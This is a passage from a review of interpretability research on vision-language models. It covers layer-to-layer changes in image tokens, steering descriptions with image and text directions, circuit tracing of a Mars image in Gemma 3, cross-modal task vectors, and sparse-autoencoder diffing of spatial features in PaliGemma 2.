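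Shanbhag and colleagues also report that an image token's vector changes little from one layer to the next. The cosine similarity between adjacent layers falls only to about 0.91 in the later layers. But small changes can add up over many layers. If each of 17 steps had a cosine of 0.97 and turned the vector in a new direction, the cosine between the first and last vectors would be 0.97¹⁷, or about 0.60. The gains Nikankin and colleagues report also suggest that image tokens change in ways that matter, because moving a later vector to an earlier layer would have no effect if the vectors were the same.

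### Steering pictures with directions from text

Rajaram and colleagues tried to change how LLaVA-NeXT describes a picture. For random pairs of ImageNet classes, they averaged the image tokens for each class and added the difference between the averages to every image token of a new picture. This worked well in the early and middle layers. When they steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, keeping the outdoor setting. The effect weakened in later layers, which agrees with their finding that the model makes little use of image tokens there.

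They then built the same kind of direction from text. One version was the difference between the output-matrix rows for the two class names, and the other was the difference between the vectors the model computes when it reads those names. Neither steered the descriptions any better than random vectors did. This is direct evidence that image and text directions are not interchangeable in an ordinary connector-based model.

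The choice of layer may partly explain the failure. Rajaram and colleagues took a class name's vector from the same layer as the image tokens they wanted to change, but Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens usually resemble text from a later layer. A text vector from layer 16 might therefore steer image tokens at layer 4. VISTA's replacements show that text directions can work at image positions after training has pushed the image tokens towards text features. It is still unclear how well they would work without such training if the layers were better matched.

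### Tracing a picture of Mars

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, 2026) traced how Gemma 3 4B gets from an image to an answer. They trained transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce a feed-forward network's computation rather than its input. This let them estimate how much one feature contributes to a later one on a given prompt, by multiplying the first feature's activation by the strength of the connection between them. People labelled the features and grouped similar ones.

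For a picture of Mars followed by "This is the planet", the traced path ran from a general visual feature for planets through more specific ones to a feature that responded to both the appearance of Mars and its name. Across Yang and colleagues' examples, such joint features appeared only from about layer 20 of 34, whereas Wybitul and colleagues had found that images and words align in the first ten layers of the same model. Both findings can be right, because a transcoder can give the picture and the word separate features even if their directions are similar. Early features are also harder for people to label because they respond to small patterns. Yang and colleagues did report an exception, in which the digits in a picture of a sum activated features for numbers in the lower layers.

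Yang and colleagues tested the Mars path by suppressing its visual features in the middle layers and activating those they had found for a picture of Earth. Later features and the final answer changed to Earth. The features therefore influence the answer, at least in the altered model, where transcoders replaced the feed-forward networks. But both sets of features came from pictures, so the swap can't show whether they do the same work as the features that respond to the words "Mars" and "Earth". Activating the features for the word "Earth" instead would test that directly.

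### Carrying a task from text to images

In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) moved activations between text and images, but these activations represented a task rather than an object. If a prompt lists "Greece: Athens" and four similar pairs, the vector at the last colon comes to represent something like "give the capital". Researchers call this a task vector. Luo and colleagues copied it to the same layer and position in a run that contained only a picture, such as a country's flag. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was right.

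They tested six tasks, which also included naming an animal's young and the colour of a food. Always giving the most common answer from the examples would score 14%. These are the average scores for each combination, with gaps where a combination wasn't possible or the researchers didn't test it:

| Source of the task vector | Query | LLaVA-1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
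| Text examples | Text | 59% | 34% | 65% |
| Text examples | Image | 32% | 31% | 51% |
| Image examples | Text | | 25% | 42% |
| Image examples | Image | | 20% | 31% |
| Text examples in the original language model | Image | 37% | | 52% |

On average, task vectors from text worked better on images than task vectors from images did. Luo and colleagues suggest that image examples are noisier because the model has to recognise each picture before it can work out the task. The scores fit this explanation, since vectors from images also did worse on text. The loss seems to come more from the source of the vector than from any mismatch between images and text. Text vectors still failed on some tasks. In LLaVA, they did no better than always giving the most common answer when naming animals' young or the flavours of foods.

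The last row of the table is the most informative about where shared features come from. Luo and colleagues took the task vector from the language model before it had been trained on any images, and it worked at least as well as the one from the finished vision-language model. The two vectors had an average cosine of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.89 for Idefics2, compared with 0.58 for mismatched pairs. The representation of "give the capital" therefore came from text, and the model could apply it to a flag. This takes more than naming what is in the image, because the model has to identify the country from its flag and then recall the capital. The result is good evidence that vision-language models reuse what they learned from text.

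This result doesn't show that the flag and the country's name have interchangeable vectors. The colon is a text position, and by then attention may have converted the flag's content into a form the text-trained task can use. In Idefics2, the vectors for the example pictures and words still formed separate groups at a layer where the task vectors grouped by task.

### What training on images changes in the language model

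In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) compared three language models with the vision-language models built from them. They took an existing sparse autoencoder for each language model and trained it further on the vision-language model's activations. Each feature kept its number, so they could compare its direction before and after this training. They used only activations from text positions, where the model combines the question with information from the image.

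In PaliGemma 2, 96.4% of about 426,000 features kept their direction, 3.4% rotated, and 0.2% had no counterpart in the original dictionary. This suggests that training on images mostly reuses existing structure, although the method makes that result more likely. The new dictionary began as a copy of the old one, and a feature that is never active during the further training will hardly move. Nearly half of the features were inactive on the questions about pictures. When the researchers trained dictionaries on image tokens instead, the directions changed much more in the early layers.

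The features that rotated and were active with pictures included ones for "right side of", "close to" and "facing", and others for reading signs and digits. Batra and colleagues searched for spatial features only among the quarter of features that had rotated most, so their results don't show that spatial features rotate more than others. For PaliGemma 2, this quarter included features with cosines of up to 0.88, a rotation of 28 degrees. Some of the rotation is training noise, since two dictionaries that differed only in random seed and data order had an average cosine of 0.93. The ten main spatial features were more stable, at 0.98. Retraining the dictionary on the original language model, using the same questions without pictures, would show how much of the rotation comes from the change of text.

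Next, the researchers removed single features from the text positions in every layer and left the image tokens unchanged. They tested the model on yes-or-no statements about where things are in a picture. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for PaliGemma 2 before its final instruction tuning and for the finished model.

| Feature removed | Before instruction tuning | Finished model |
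| --- | --- | --- |
| Right side of | −2.1 | −30.6 |
| Close to | −7.5 | −18.3 |
| Ahead of | −10.3 | −10.3 |
| Behind | +1.6 | −8.0 |
| Facing | +3.3 | −6.9 |
| Average of ten features | −3.2 | −12.3 |

In the finished model, accuracy on general questions about images changed by no more than 1 point, and removing random features lowered accuracy on the spatial statements by only 0.5 points on average. Removing the strongest spatial features from LLaVA-MORE and InternVL3.5 had similar effects, with average drops of 10.1 and 14.6 points. Removing any one of five text-reading features from PaliGemma 2 lowered its score on the matching kind of text-reading question by 10 to 28 points. These features clearly matter for the tasks, although Batra and colleagues report the strongest from a large pool.

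It is less clear that the spatial features represent what the model sees. When the researchers replaced the picture with plain grey and kept the question, the spatial features lost only 8.3% of their average activation, compared with 36.8% for the text-reading features. Removing the feature for "right side of" might therefore stop the model from understanding the phrase, rather than from locating the object. The spatial words can't be the only trigger, because the researchers discarded features that stopped activating when they replaced the original question with a neutral one. A better test would be to remove the same feature and ask spatial questions with no picture. If accuracy fell there too, the model would be using the feature for both images and text.

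Batra and colleagues compare the two versions and infer that PaliGemma 2 learned most of these spatial features through multimodal training. However, the earlier version had already trained on images, so the comparison can't show which features came from text. That version may also have done little better than guessing on yes-or-no statements, in which case removing a feature couldn't lower its score by much. The results fit quite well with a middle position, in which training on images adds few new features but adjusts some existing ones and makes the model rely on them more.

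### When a perfect swap is not enough

If a connector turned a photograph of a dog into exactly the vector that a frozen language model computes for the word "dog" in a sentence, swapping the two would work in both directions and for every question. The language model would still have learned the concept from text alone. A jointly trained model that learned the concept from both images and text could pass the same swaps. Passing them shows how a finished model uses a feature, but not whether the feature came from text alone or from both.

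One way to distinguish a learned abstraction from a connector trained to fit text is to test details that text seldom describes, such as how far apart a cat's ears sit. If an activation from a photograph lets the model answer a written question about such a detail, reuse of a text concept is a poor explanation. The researcher would have to check that a model trained only on text can't answer the question.

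Another way is to compare the feature before and after training on images, as Luo and colleagues did for tasks. If the older version of a dog or "left of" feature works just as well in questions about pictures, the model is reusing it. If the newer version works better on text-only questions about visual topics, and restoring the older version removes that advantage, then training on images helped form the feature. Wu and colleagues' matched pairs of models would suit this test.
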